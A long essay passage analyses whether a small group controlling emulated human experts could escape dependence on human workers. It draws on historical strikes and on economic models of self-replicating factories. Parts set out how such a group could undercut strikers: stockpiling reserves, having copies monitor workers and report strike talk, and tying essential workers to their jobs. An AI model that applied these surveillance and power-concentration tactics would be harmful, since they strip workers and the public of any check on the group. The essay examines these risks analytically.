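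Office workers also refused to cooperate. Kapp could not get his proclamation typed. Officials at the state bank would not sign for the money he needed, and the men he sent to take it by force refused to do so. Brecht (1966), in *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920 (Retrospective Account, 1966)*, recalls carrying the chancellery's official stamps out in his overcoat. He attributes the collapse equally to the shallowness of the plot, the workers' resistance and the loyalty of most senior officials. He was a senior official himself, so he may have overstated their role.

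An emulated workforce would have written Kapp's proclamation in seconds and given him as many clerks as he wanted. But those clerks would have needed electricity, which Berlin's power workers had cut off. If the computers running them had enough generator fuel for a day or two, the clerks would have stopped working before Kapp resigned.

The Kapp Putsch is weaker evidence of how a strike would fare against a determined ruler. Kapp and Lüttwitz were unwilling to turn the army on Berliners, and by the end the police and some of the troops had changed sides. A few weeks later, the restored government sent more than 45,000 troops against armed workers in the Ruhr, the industrial region that the strike had paralysed, and killed over a thousand of the workers.

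### The Iranian oil strikes

Iran's oil workers were a much smaller group. Jafari, in *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*, puts them at 2.3 percent of the country's workers (roughly 80,000 people), or 4.5 percent (roughly 160,000) with subcontractors' staff. But oil paid for most of the state's spending. Time's *A grim week of strikes, slowdowns and lingering discontent* reported that a strike by 37,000 refinery workers in 1978 was costing the government about $60 million a day, or $1,600 per striker. The Harvard Crimson (1978) gives a similar rate of loss, more than $1 billion over 15 days.

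Force worked at first. Soldiers occupied the oil installations in November, and the authorities arrested about 200 strike leaders (Jafari, 2018, *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran*). Most workers had returned by 19 November, and by 2 December output was almost back to its usual 6 million barrels a day. Then the workers struck again, this time to remove the Shah, Iran's monarch. By mid-December output was well below a million barrels a day. Threats of dismissal raised it to 2.2 million on 17 December, but by the 30th it had fallen to 250,000. Iran itself needed about 960,000 barrels a day in winter, so households, bakeries and the army ran short of fuel.

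Events at the Abadan refinery show why the government could not simply put people back to work. On 16 December some of the operators who ran the refining units returned, but their unit needed maintenance and the maintenance workers were still on strike, so production stopped. Soldiers surrounded the central workshop, where the men switched on their machines but did no work. Ten days later the authorities in Tehran assembled 500 mostly retired workers and restarted one unit, which produced 17,000 barrels a day, less than 2 percent of what the country needed.

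Managers at Abadan also wanted to pay only the people who had kept working. The office staff who ran the payroll computers refused to calculate wages that way and eventually calculated everyone's. Copies could have taken over the payroll immediately.

Emulations could also have replaced the foreign experts. According to Phillips (1979), in *The Iranian Oil Crisis*, about 1,000 foreigners, most of them American, had supervised oil production. On 23 December gunmen killed the American head of the company that ran the southern oil fields. Many foreigners then left, and the little production they had maintained stopped. Phillips reports an industry estimate that without them Iran would need three months to get back to 3 million barrels a day, even if its equipment was intact. Emulated supervisors would have had no reason to flee, but they could not have serviced the unit at Abadan.

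The strikes helped to bring down the monarchy in February 1979, but the oil workers did not keep that power. In late December 1978 the exiled cleric Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the opposition, had set up a committee that gradually took control of the strikes. When he ordered everyone back to work in February, about 15,000 of the industry's 67,000 workers ignored him, Phillips reports. MERIP (1980) quotes a former government adviser who thought, months after the revolution, that real power still lay in the oil fields and refineries. But by late 1981 Khomeini's supporters had monopolised the state, and the repression that followed broke up the workers' councils.

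Jafari (2014) argues in *Reasons to Revolt* that the workers knew well how much they could disrupt. According to *Linkages of oil and politics* (2019), however, they lacked an independent organisation. Stopping the oil was enough to bring down one ruler, but it did not force the next to share power.

### The British miners' strike

British miners had repeatedly defeated governments before 1984. They won a large pay rise in 1972, and a second dispute two years later helped bring down Edward Heath's government. In February 1981 Margaret Thatcher's government planned to close 23 pits, but the country had only six weeks' supply of coal, and the threat of a national strike made her back down. By the time the miners struck three years later, in March 1984, the government had stockpiled at least six months' supply.

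A stock that covers S weeks of normal use lasts longer, S/(1 − f) weeks, if other sources meet a fraction f of demand. With no other supplies, six months' coal would have run out in early September 1984. But more than a fifth of the miners, many of them around Nottingham, kept working from the start of the strike. Power stations burned more oil, and ships brought foreign coal. If these sources together met half of demand, the stock would have lasted 52 weeks, almost exactly as long as the strike. At the same rate, the 1981 stock would have lasted 12 weeks.

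The timing also helped the government, because demand for heating falls in spring. The union had not held a national ballot, which divided the miners and weakened support from other unions. Police from across the country stopped pickets from closing the working pits and made more than 11,000 arrests. The miners went back to work in March 1985 without an agreement, and within a decade the government had closed most of the pits and sold the rest.

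A much smaller union might have changed the result. The law required an official called a deputy or overman to supervise all coal mining. In the autumn of 1984, these officials' 17,000-member union voted by 82 percent to strike, which would have shut even the Nottingham pits. Its leaders called off the strike in return for a promise of independent reviews of pit closures. The government had resisted about 140,000 miners for months, but it offered the deputies this concession before they had missed a shift.

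Copies could have done a deputy's paperwork and watched a tunnel by camera, but they could not have walked through it to test for gas. A ruler could have changed the law that required such inspections. The pits would then have been open but more dangerous, and some of the working miners might have refused to go down.

### Foreign workers in Qatar

Qatar has about three million inhabitants, of whom about a tenth are citizens. Foreigners, largely from South Asia, make up about 95 percent of the workforce. Few countries rely more heavily on foreign labour, yet the ruling family governs without these workers' consent. Even the citizens have little say. They elected members of the national legislative council for the first time in 2021, and in a 2024 referendum they approved a return to appointment by the emir.

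The Gulf's traditional labour system, kafala, ties a foreigner's right to live in the country to one employer. In Qatar the employer could also stop him from changing jobs or going home. Between 2018 and 2020 the government stopped requiring exit permits for most workers and allowed them to change jobs without their employer's consent. In March 2021 it introduced a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals a month, about $275, with extra for food and housing if the employer doesn't provide them. An electrician working on a Texas data centre at $35 an hour earns about that much in a day, although the Qatari minimum is for the least skilled work.

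Foreign workers in Qatar cannot form or join a trade union. Companies may have joint committees with some members elected by workers, but these committees cannot call a strike. When at least 60 workers protested in Doha in August 2022 over months of unpaid wages, the authorities detained some of them and deported several.

Pressure from abroad probably did more than protests to bring about the reforms. In 2014, while Qatar was preparing to host the 2022 football World Cup, union representatives filed a complaint against it at the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. A group that cared less about its reputation would have had less reason to change. Rules can also become stricter again. In July 2025, neighbouring Kuwait began requiring foreigners in private companies to get their employer's approval before leaving the country.

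Qatar cannot do without its foreign workers as a group, but almost any one of them is easy to replace. A striker can lose his job, his bed and his right to stay in the country at the same time, often while he still owes money to the agent who recruited him. Plenty of people in poorer countries would take the job. The main check on this is that the workers' home governments can stop sending them. The Philippines stopped sending workers to Kuwait in February 2018 after the murder of a Filipino maid, and lifted the ban that May when Kuwait agreed to better protections.

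Copied experts would suit such a country well. They could replace the foreign engineers and managers, who are the hardest to recruit, and coach newly arrived labourers in their own languages. New labourers would then become useful sooner, so employers could dismiss existing ones even more easily.

### How copied experts would change the balance

Workers have the most power where everything else stops soon after they do. The table gives rough estimates of how soon that would happen to a group that depends on copied experts and has a well-stocked data centre. The estimates are based on the reserves and failure rates of existing data centres, and each row assumes that only the workers it lists are on strike.

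| Who stops work | What the group relies on | How long it could last |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers, managers, clerks | Copies | Indefinitely |
| Power-station workers and fuel drivers | Generator fuel on site | A day or two |
| Pump and cooling technicians | Spare pumps | Months |
| Server technicians | Working servers | Years |
| Chip-factory workers | Existing chips and spares | Years |
| Builders | Existing buildings | Indefinitely, without growth |

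A few dozen people striking at a gas plant could do more damage in a week than thousands of striking builders could in a year. The emulated workforce could reduce their power as Thatcher reduced the miners', by building up reserves and finding a second source of energy. Solar panels and large batteries would extend the time it could run without the plant workers from a day or two to months or years. People would have to install this equipment first, and they would have the most leverage during that work.

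Reserves only have to last until replacements are ready. If expert coaching let newcomers do most of an electrician's work after three months instead of a four-year apprenticeship, a group with six months of reserves could dismiss the entire crew. Workers in the jobs that take longest to learn, such as work on high-voltage equipment, would then have the most bargaining power in a strike. Driverless lorries would weaken the drivers' position, although someone would still have to connect the fuel hose.

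Strikers also have to organise. At Abadan, apprentices carried messages between departments, and the oil industry's telephone network linked the sites. The strike centred on the central workshop, which had a few hundred experienced men. The operators, who worked in small teams, were among the last to join. Most technicians at a highly automated site would work more like the operators. If they wore cameras and earpieces, copies could listen to nearly everything they said at work and report anyone who mentioned a strike. But a dozen technicians could agree over dinner to stop work, and there would be nobody else on site to persuade.

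Copies would also make coercion more effective. Soldiers could make the men at Abadan turn on their machines, but the men worked slowly or pretended to work. An emulated machinist watching each bench would have recognised this at once, though she would have had more trouble spotting a bolt deliberately left loose out of the camera's view. Threats can also drive workers away. More than 6,000 Iranian oil workers resigned in December 1978 as the government tried to force them back to work.

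The group's cheapest option would often be to pay its few essential workers extremely well. Giving 3,300 mechanics an extra $100,000 each per year would cost $330 million, about 1 percent of what the Abilene campus cost to build. The group's need for manual labour would then benefit 3,300 families without making the group any more accountable to the rest of the population. Similarly, the British deputies settled for a concession that did little for the miners.

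Offering essential workers money is less effective when they want changes that would benefit everyone. Iranian officials ended the first oil strikes in the autumn of 1978 by making concessions, but within weeks the workers were demanding the release of all political prisoners and an end to martial law. They had relatives and neighbours among the protesters. A group that expected such demands could recruit its mechanics from abroad or house them far from everyone else.

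### Oil states and building booms

Binder's warning that automation could make every state resemble an oil state concerns the point when machines do all the physical work. The Shah ruled an oil state but still needed the people who pumped and refined the oil. Qatar, whose income comes mainly from natural gas, has avoided his problem by sharing that income with a small number of citizens and hiring foreigners it can send home. Like these states, a group with copied experts and mediocre robots would depend on fewer people than an ordinary government does, and would have to choose whether to win them over or make them replaceable.

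But manual workers could become more valuable before full automation. If AI could do all cognitive work, Binder expects investors to rush to build robots, automated factories and computer chips, and to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. He thinks it plausible that factory employment would rise while the boom lasted. Copied engineers could start a similar boom, though if only one small group had them, the effect would probably be local, like the high wages around Abilene.

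Workers' gains would depend partly on how many other people could do their jobs. Displaced office workers would hold wages down, at least in jobs they could learn quickly. Binder similarly says that people freed from other tasks could do those that machines still can't. A government could also bring in migrant workers. Qatar's population grew from about 1.7 million in 2010 to nearly 3 million in 2022, during one of the largest building booms in the world, and the legal minimum wage at the end of the boom was still $275 a month.

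When labour is scarce, rulers may also try to stop workers from leaving. After the Black Death killed a third or more of England's population in the 1340s, Parliament tried to hold wages at their old level, but employers competed for workers and pay eventually rose. Landowners in much of eastern Europe later responded to a labour shortage by binding peasants to their estates. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarce labour produces serfdom only where the government helps landowners stop peasants from moving. A small group that controlled a government could similarly bind electricians to their jobs, using copies of emulated clerks to track every one of them.

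The boom might not last long. In Binder's model, robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. Manual workers would have about that long to turn high wages into something more lasting, such as shares in the robots or enforceable limits on the group's power. Iran's oil workers lost their councils less than three years after the Shah fell.

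## Factories that could copy themselves

Manual workers would permanently lose their bargaining power if machines could build, run and repair more machines without human help. A small group with copied experts would then need people only until it had one complete set of such machines. In the summer of 1980, a NASA team in California worked out what a set might contain when it designed a factory for the Moon that would build copies of itself.

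### The lunar factory

NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes an automated factory on the Moon. The team chose the Moon for its plentiful minerals and advantages for manufacturing, and chose automation because sending human workers there would be expensive and dangerous. The factory would start as a "seed" of 100 tons, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. Robots would unpack the seed into a round factory 120 metres across, which would then make another 100 tons of its own components in each working year.

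Five paving robots would melt the soil into basalt slabs for a floor. Mining robots would dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory and carry it to chemical plants, which would extract metals and other elements. One section would cast and cut these into parts, and another would assemble the parts into machines. A roof of solar cells would supply about 1.7 megawatts, and a central computer would run everything. The team stressed that its numbers were crude, and its estimates of the chemical plants' mass ranged from 15 to 76 tons.

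In one of the study's tables, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because the factory runs on sunlight and the lunar night lasts two weeks. After one working year of setting up, the number of factories would double every working year. Twenty calendar years after landing, there would be 512 factories, producing 51,200 tons a year. If all the existing factories worked together on each new one, there could be about 12,400 by then.

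The team mostly assumed that software would control the factory, but it also considered having people on Earth operate the machines. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to travel to the Moon and back, which would make delicate work very slow. Emulations running on the factory's own computer would avoid the delay, and would probably handle a jammed conveyor better than any software of 1980.

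### The last few percent

NASA divides closure into three kinds, which require the factory to make all its own parts (matter), power itself (energy) and control itself (information). Emulated engineers would supply most of the information. For parts, the NASA team asked whether the factory could make every kind, enough of each kind, and all of them fast enough. *Are self replicating machines feasible* points out that full closure also covers the tools that make the parts.

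Each gap in the list requires a new machine, which contains new parts of its own. Suppose the designers begin with N kinds of part, and making each kind requires on average q further kinds. The complete list then has N/(1 − q) kinds. If N is 1,000, the list grows to 2,000 when q is 0.5 and to 10,000 when q is 0.9. If q is 1 or more, the list never ends. The team was confident that a finite list exists, because human industry as a whole already makes all its own machines, but did not know how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

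Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had put achievable closure at 90 to 96 percent. The team called the rest "vitamin parts", which include microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments that weigh little but are hard to make. The lunar factory would cast most of its parts in plaster moulds, which *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, describes as accurate to about a tenth of a millimetre. A good bearing ball is round to within a thousandth of a millimetre. To make one, the factory would need hard steel, grinding machines that themselves contain good bearings, and instruments more accurate than the ball to check it.

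Chips are even harder to make. The appendix allows 7 tons for an electronics plant, which might have been plausible for simple chips, but just one of today's most advanced lithography machines, which print patterns on chips, weighs more than the entire lunar seed.

Raw materials show the same pattern. The team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of product. Processing 2 to 14 kilograms would supply over 90 percent of the materials by weight. Supplying all of them would take 45 kilograms for the lunar design, which used only 18 elements, and almost 3,000 kilograms for a factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry. Ores on Earth are far richer in rare metals than lunar soil, so a group on Earth could get materials more easily, but bearings and chips would be no easier to make.

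Imports also have to grow as fast as the factory. If each new lunar factory needs 4 to 10 tons of vitamin parts, doubling from 256 factories to 512 takes about 1,000 to 2,600 tons. A small group could stockpile chips instead, because they are light, but growth would soon use them up. A reserve of seven times the chips already in use would allow only three doublings. If the group doubled every year, the reserve would run out in three years, although it might have lasted decades if the number of computers had stayed fixed.

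Nobody has shown that the lunar factory could have made all its other parts. According to the appendix's estimates, the factory would contain about a million parts, and just listing and checking them would take tens of thousands of hours. Ten thousand emulated engineers could do 50,000 hours of checking in five hours, and then redesign the machines to use fewer kinds of parts. They would still have to build the machines to learn whether the designs worked.

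Factories on Earth were already moving in this direction. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a plan by the Japanese company Fanuc for a factory where industrial robots would make other robots, with only 100 supervisory staff. Fanuc expected output to quadruple in five years while the staff doubled. Fanuc's robots now build other robots, but the company still employs thousands of people, and its suppliers employ many more.

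### How fast an economy could grow without workers

Binder starts from the whole economy, which already has full closure as long as it includes its workers. He uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder combines the tables with data on each industry's buildings and equipment, then applies a result by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which the system could expand.

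A simple economy with two industries shows how this works. Suppose one machine can either produce 4 tonnes of steel or assemble 2 new machines in a year, and each new machine contains 2 tonnes of steel. If 100 machines are divided equally between the two industries, 50 produce 200 tonnes of steel, exactly enough for the 100 machines that the other 50 can assemble. The economy is then adding machines at a rate of 100 percent a year. If each new machine starts work at once and none wears out, the number of machines doubles in just over eight months.

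Growth depends heavily on how the machines are divided between industries. If 90 of them could only make steel and 10 could only make machines, the economy would add just 20 machines a year at first and have far more steel than it could use.

In a real economy, machines also need human operators, who can't be manufactured. Binder removes this limit by treating robots and computers as two more products. If each machine in the example needed a robot that took a tenth as much steel and machine time to make as the machine itself, the growth rate would fall by only about a tenth.

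For many industries, Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) writes this as an equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each industry, and g is the growth rate. For each unit of output, A gives the materials an industry uses up, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the equipment and buildings it needs. In this equation, everything the economy makes goes into materials, replacements or expansion. Only one mix of industries lets them all grow together at the fastest possible rate.

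Binder has 398 sectors after matching industries to products. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times, and each row includes everything in the rows above it. Round-the-clock running still allows for maintenance and cooling.

| What the calculation includes | Today's working hours | Running round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
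| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Consumption by people | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The delays in the fourth row average six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains their effect with a one-industry model. If the growth rate without delays is a, and new equipment starts work after a delay τ, the growth rate g satisfies g = a·e^(−gτ). In the steel example, where a is 1 per year, a six-month delay raises the doubling time from eight months to twelve, and a two-year delay raises it to about twenty months.

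Binder considers most of these figures conservative because they assume the production methods of 2017, which suited expensive human workers. Machines don't need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. He also finds that, if labour were free, American industry could have copied its equipment more than twice as fast with its 1947 methods as with today's, because the older methods used more workers and less machinery. Allowing for such changes shortens his estimated doubling time to between four and eight months. But labour-intensive methods would not suit a group whose robots were slow or scarce.

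### Starting from today's factories

Today's economy, like the badly divided steel economy, has the wrong mix of industries for rapid growth. Machinery is about 1 percent of American output and would have to be 17 percent. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change without letting people's living standards fall. Binder tracks electricity and other utilities because everything depends on them and they are slow to expand.

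Utilities take 2.4 years to double even if factories run round the clock and there are no construction delays, and four to five years with realistic delays and people consuming part of the gains. The second doubling is faster than the first. If half of output is invested and new capital takes six months to come into use, the first takes 4.3 years and the second 2.3. Demolishing unneeded buildings for their materials saves a few months at most, largely because most of the surplus is housing.

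A simpler calculation in the same part applies more directly to a small group. It assumes that investors fund a fully automated set of factories, which reinvests everything it makes, and keep adding outside money. The automated sector matches the rest of the economy in about five years if they invest 13 percent of the country's output each year, and in about twelve if they invest 0.1 percent. Investing less than a hundredth as much adds only about seven years because most of the growth comes from the factories themselves. In the United States, 0.1 percent of output is about $30 billion a year, roughly the cost of one Abilene campus.

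This is probably the most encouraging estimate for a small group, but the calculation ignores the fact that real factories have a minimum size. An advanced chip factory can cost $20 billion, and nobody can build one at a thousandth of the scale. NASA found that even a chemical plant for the Moon, of the type it wanted, could not be made much lighter than a ton. Until the group could afford at least one of every kind of factory, it would have to buy from other owners, who could refuse to sell.

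### Two other routes to about a year

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how quickly self-copying robots could double in number, given today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control them. These estimates are in the same Forethought note as the tenfold estimate for directed labour.

Their first method compares the value factories add in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. They cite the Bureau of Economic Analysis, a government statistics agency, and say American manufacturing produced $2.6 billion of value in 2022 with $5.4 billion of capital. Both figures should almost certainly be in trillions. Binder, using the same agency's data, puts all private plant and equipment in the country at about $27 trillion, and $5.4 billion would pay for about a sixth of the Abilene campus. The mistake doesn't affect the result, because the method uses only the ratio,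 and dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives a doubling time of about two years.

They then shorten it to a year or less, guessing that very capable AI would make factories two to four times as productive. Emulated experts might achieve some of that gain, but they would be no cleverer than the people they were copied from, so two years seems the better figure for a copied workforce.

The second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot would do three times as much work by running day and night, and that control by a very capable AI would double that, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because the robots would also have to build new factories, and building them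 quickly is expensive. Then they halve it because AI would replace the office workers whose salaries are part of the robot's price.

In household tests, robots controlled by people took about six times as long as bare hands. At that speed, Davidson and Hadshar's robot would earn $40,000 a year and take two and a half years to pay for itself, even without their allowance for new factories. The number of robots would grow only if they lasted longer than that. If the payback time is P years and robots last L years on average, their number grows at a yearly rate of about 1/P − 1/L. With P at 2.5 and L at 5, it doubles every three and a half years.

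The agreement between these estimates and Binder's is weaker evidence than it looks, because Binder and a colleague suggested Davidson and Hadshar's first method, and all three calculations assume that robots can do every physical job. In practice, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, although solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

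Carl Shulman expects faster growth. He argues in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024) that once robots can do any physical work, growth will depend on how quickly the machine economy can copy all its components, not on the size of the human population. Some complex living things copy themselves in days, so a doubling every few months could be a conservative estimate.

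Animals show that the laws of physics allow fast copying, but a rat can have pups in a few weeks partly because it eats grain, in which a plant has already done much of the chemistry. The rat depends on other organisms much as the lunar factory depends on imported chips. Binder's estimates are based on existing machines, so they are a better guide than animals are to the first years of a copied workforce.

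### Whether an emulation could run the machines

Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, and would need only suitable machinery. Some remote jobs, such as animation and mechanical engineering, require a good sense of space and of how objects move, and some require real-time control. The step from remote to physical work is open to doubt, because an engineer who can design a valve may be very bad at fitting one.

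Emulations don't need this step, because a group could emulate the fitter. The remaining doubts concern the robot hands the fitter would use, and Binder's figures give some idea of how much poor hands would matter. In one pessimistic case, he makes both robots and computing ten times as expensive. The doubling time at today's working hours then rises from 1.2 years to 2.1, not counting delays and consumption. Needing six slow robots in place of one fast one would be a similar burden, so slowness alone would not prevent rapid growth. However, the slow robots would take up more room and leave expensive machinery idle while they finished. Buying more robots also wouldn't help with a job that no robot could do. The next section considers how much a few such jobs would hold the group back.

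Computing could be a bigger problem for emulations than for AI. Binder assumes that software can match a human brain with a quadrillion calculations a second, though the true figure could be about a hundred times higher or lower. On that assumption, a server with eight H100 chips, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 workers. An emulation also has to model the brain's biology, which may take far more computing than the work itself.

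If each emulation needed one H100, the server could run eight emulations around the clock and replace about 35 full-time workers, at nearly four times Binder's cost per worker, which is within his pessimistic case. If each needed a hundred chips, the computing for one full-time worker would cost about $1.2 million, more than 350 times his figure. Binder accepts that costs a thousand times higher than he assumed could slow growth substantially, but expects them to fall quickly. Until costs fell, the group would have to let simpler software run most of its robots and save emulations for difficult moments.

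### Chips and unwritten skill

A reader of Binder's series thought that chips might be the main bottleneck, because doubling the output of such a complicated industry every year would be hard. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that investors could make up for slow construction by building more factories at once. He added that he had not looked into it in detail, and that the problem might be hidden inside a larger sector of his model.

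His reply is not very reassuring, because chips can be hard to produce even if they make up a small share of total cost, just as they were hard for the lunar factory to produce despite their low weight. Another reader suggested that older types of chip would be easier to produce in large numbers. A group could use these to control motors and welding arms, but running its emulations on them would take many more chips and much more electricity.

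Copying helps with one part of the problem. New chip factories normally have to train staff or poach experienced ones, while a group with emulated engineers could give every new factory the same experienced crew on its first day. But in 2023, TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona factory because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. Emulated installers would know how to do this work, but each would need a robot capable of doing it.

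### Metals and energy

Binder expects no general shortage of minerals. Mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so even much higher costs would hardly slow growth. Iron and aluminium are plentiful. Copper is the most worrying of the major metals. Miners now dig ore that is about 0.5 percent copper, compared with 2 percent in 1900. Binder estimates in an appendix on minerals that this would fall to about 0.15 percent by the time the economy had grown tenfold.

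At concentrations below roughly 0.1 percent, copper atoms are mostly locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, though the equipment becomes somewhat larger. An aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper wire to carry the same current, but weighs half as much.

Oil would run short much sooner. Binder calculates that building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Coal is plentiful, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate. His round-the-clock doubling time rises from about 11 months to 18 with solar power and four-hour batteries, before construction delays, and to about 17 with nuclear power. Binder agreed with a reader who objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough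 for a reliable supply, so the solar figure is too optimistic.

These limits apply to a world economy that has doubled several times, so a small group would not reach them until it had grown large. Its first difficulty would be acquiring a copper mine or persuading a mine's owner to keep selling it copper.

### Regulation and slow adoption

Governments could forbid automated factories. Binder argues that the factories would then move to a more permissive state or country, which would soon become much richer, and that others would find it hard to hold out. This is a good reason to expect that someone would build them, but a weaker reason to expect that any particular group could, because its government might forbid the factories or they might be seized once they became valuable. A group that already controlled a country could authorize its own factories.

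Companies are also slow to adopt new technology. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Binder thinks a few years' delay would matter little in the long run. Binder also thinks AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or railways, because an employer can simply give them a job. Emulations fit this description better than most AI because they could read existing manuals and talk to existing staff. A group using them in its own factories would also not have to persuade anyone else to adopt them.

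Some readers doubted that there would be enough customers, since people can use only so many cars. Others answered that governments and companies might keep building for an arms race, or to remake the world to fit an ideology. The small group needs no customers if it wants the machines for itself.

None of these replies shows that such growth will happen. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026), objects that Binder's work shows rapid growth is possible but barely addresses how likely it is. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* makes a similar point about the standard economic models, which predict accelerating growth if machines replace all labour but may leave out other bottlenecks.

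### Smaller machines and living ones

Small machines could copy themselves faster than large ones. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that most industrial processes run five times as fast if everything is five times smaller, because parts and tools travel shorter distances. Ovens and electric motors are among the exceptions. He calculated a doubling time of about five weeks. Each product would have only 1/125 of the usual mass, but the miniature factories could multiply first and build full-sized ones later. Bearings and gears would have to be five times more accurate, making some of the vitamin parts even harder to produce.

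At the extreme, machines might assemble products atom by atom. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world*, a conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, puts this stage after robot factories and discusses the case for an economy that doubles every week. Nobody has built such machines. Copied researchers could work on the designs very quickly, but they would have to test them in a laboratory, using whatever human or robot labour was available.

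Living cells are the only self-copying machines that already work. Davidson and Hadshar note that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and suggest that engineered organisms might one day multiply and then switch to building more complicated machines. Bacteria in steel tanks already make insulin and enzymes with very little manual work, though people still have to clean the tanks. No organism yet makes anything like a transformer or a bearing.

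## How many people would still be needed

Until machines can do every physical job, a group with copied experts will need some human workers. The number depends on which jobs the machines can't do, how spread out those jobs are, and how long the group can wait for someone to do them. The table compares the main cases for a group that already has a well-stocked data centre and machines like those of 2026.

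| Case | Work left for people | Where it is | When the group would feel their absence | What a robot would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a data centre | Pumps, breakers, cables, servers | One site | Minutes to months | Ordinary hands, familiar equipment |
| Electricity | Fuel, plant repairs, fallen lines | A few plants, long lines | A day or two | Climbing, high-voltage work outdoors |
| Policing | Patrols, searches, arrests | Wherever people live | Hours or days | Human speed, careful force |
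| Road freight | Loading, cleaning, breakdowns | Depots and roadsides | Days or weeks | Many kinds of repair |
| Mining | Tyres, explosives, seized bolts | Large pits, far apart | Months or years | Great strength, work in mud and dust |
| Chip factories | Calibration, rare repairs | A few factories, many suppliers | Years | Precise hands, many kinds of machine |
| Construction | Wiring, pipes, joints | A new site each time | Only when it wants to grow | Skilled hands in crowded rooms |

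The jobs that keep the computers running from day to day are urgent but nearly all in one place, while most of the scattered jobs can wait. If every iron ore mine closed tomorrow, chip factories could keep working until their suppliers ran out of steel. Policing is both scattered and urgent, so it is the hardest job to cover with a few people or robots. Repairing power lines is nearly as hard to cover, though a group could avoid it by generating electricity beside its computers.

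### Epoch AI's model of unlimited remote work

In 2025 Epoch AI published a model by Matthew Barnett of an economy in which AI has taken over all remote work but no physical work. The calculation depends only on how much digital work is available, so it applies equally to emulations. Leaving out a constant for the level of technology, the equation is:

Y = [aR^ρ + (1 − a)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, R is the amount of remote work and N is the amount of physical work, each measured so that today's level is 1. The share a is the weight of remote work in today's production. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If σ is below 1, the scarcer kind of work limits output.

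Barnett puts a at 0.34. In his pessimistic case σ is 0.5, which makes ρ equal to −1 and simplifies the equation:

Y = 1/(0.34/R + 0.66/N)

Ten times as much remote work then raises output by 44 percent. As R grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and output levels off at 1/0.66, about 1.5 times today's. It levels off because the country gains engineers and accountants but has no more builders or mechanics than before.

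Output can rise further if displaced office workers take up physical work. By Barnett's figure, 34 of every 100 workers could join the other 66. If they all did, N would rise by a factor of 1.5 and output would reach 2.3 times today's level. Barnett assumes that about half would move, which would bring output to 1.9 times today's level. This is why he says the economy could double even in the pessimistic case. A small group could not count on this part of the gain, because it depends on displaced workers agreeing to do manual work for the group that replaced them.

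The result is extremely sensitive to σ. The table shows what a thousandfold increase in remote work would do if nobody changed jobs.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 10 | 300 times |

Barnett thinks an elasticity well above 1 is more likely, and considers a tenfold expansion of the American economy probable. He says tens of billions of digital workers could expand it a hundredfold to a thousandfold. If each worker were an emulation that needed one H100 chip, ten billion of them would fill about ten thousand data-centre campuses the size of the one in Abilene. Those campuses would have to be built before the economy could grow 300-fold.

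### How much work is remote

Barnett got his 34 percent by asking an AI model, GPT-4o, to classify every task in the US government's database of occupations. An earlier study by Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman had found that people could do 37 percent of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46 percent of all wages. Barnett's figure is a share of tasks rather than jobs. In his data, all five main tasks could be done remotely in only 13 percent of occupations. Copies could therefore take over a third of the tasks without freeing a third of the workers. To free that many, employers would have to reorganise jobs so that one person did the physical parts of several.

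*Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) gives a newer, higher estimate, with 48.9 percent of American working time purely digital. Another 14.8 percent involves observing or moving around without handling anything in particular, 16.2 percent handling objects in orderly places such as production lines, and 19.5 percent handling them in disorderly ones. The remaining 0.6 percent requires fast, coordinated movement under time pressure. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga had three AI models classify nearly 24,000 activities and weighted the results by the time American workers spend on them. They split up mixed tasks, so that diagnosing a heating system counts as digital but repairing it does not.

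The next table applies Barnett's equation to these shares, with an elasticity of 0.5. Each row assumes an unlimited supply of the work it lists. For the last two rows, this would also require an unlimited supply of machines.

| Work that copies and machines can do | Share of all work | Output if nobody changes jobs | Output if all displaced workers do the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote tasks (Barnett) | 34% | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
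| Purely digital work | 48.9% | 2.0 times | 3.8 times |
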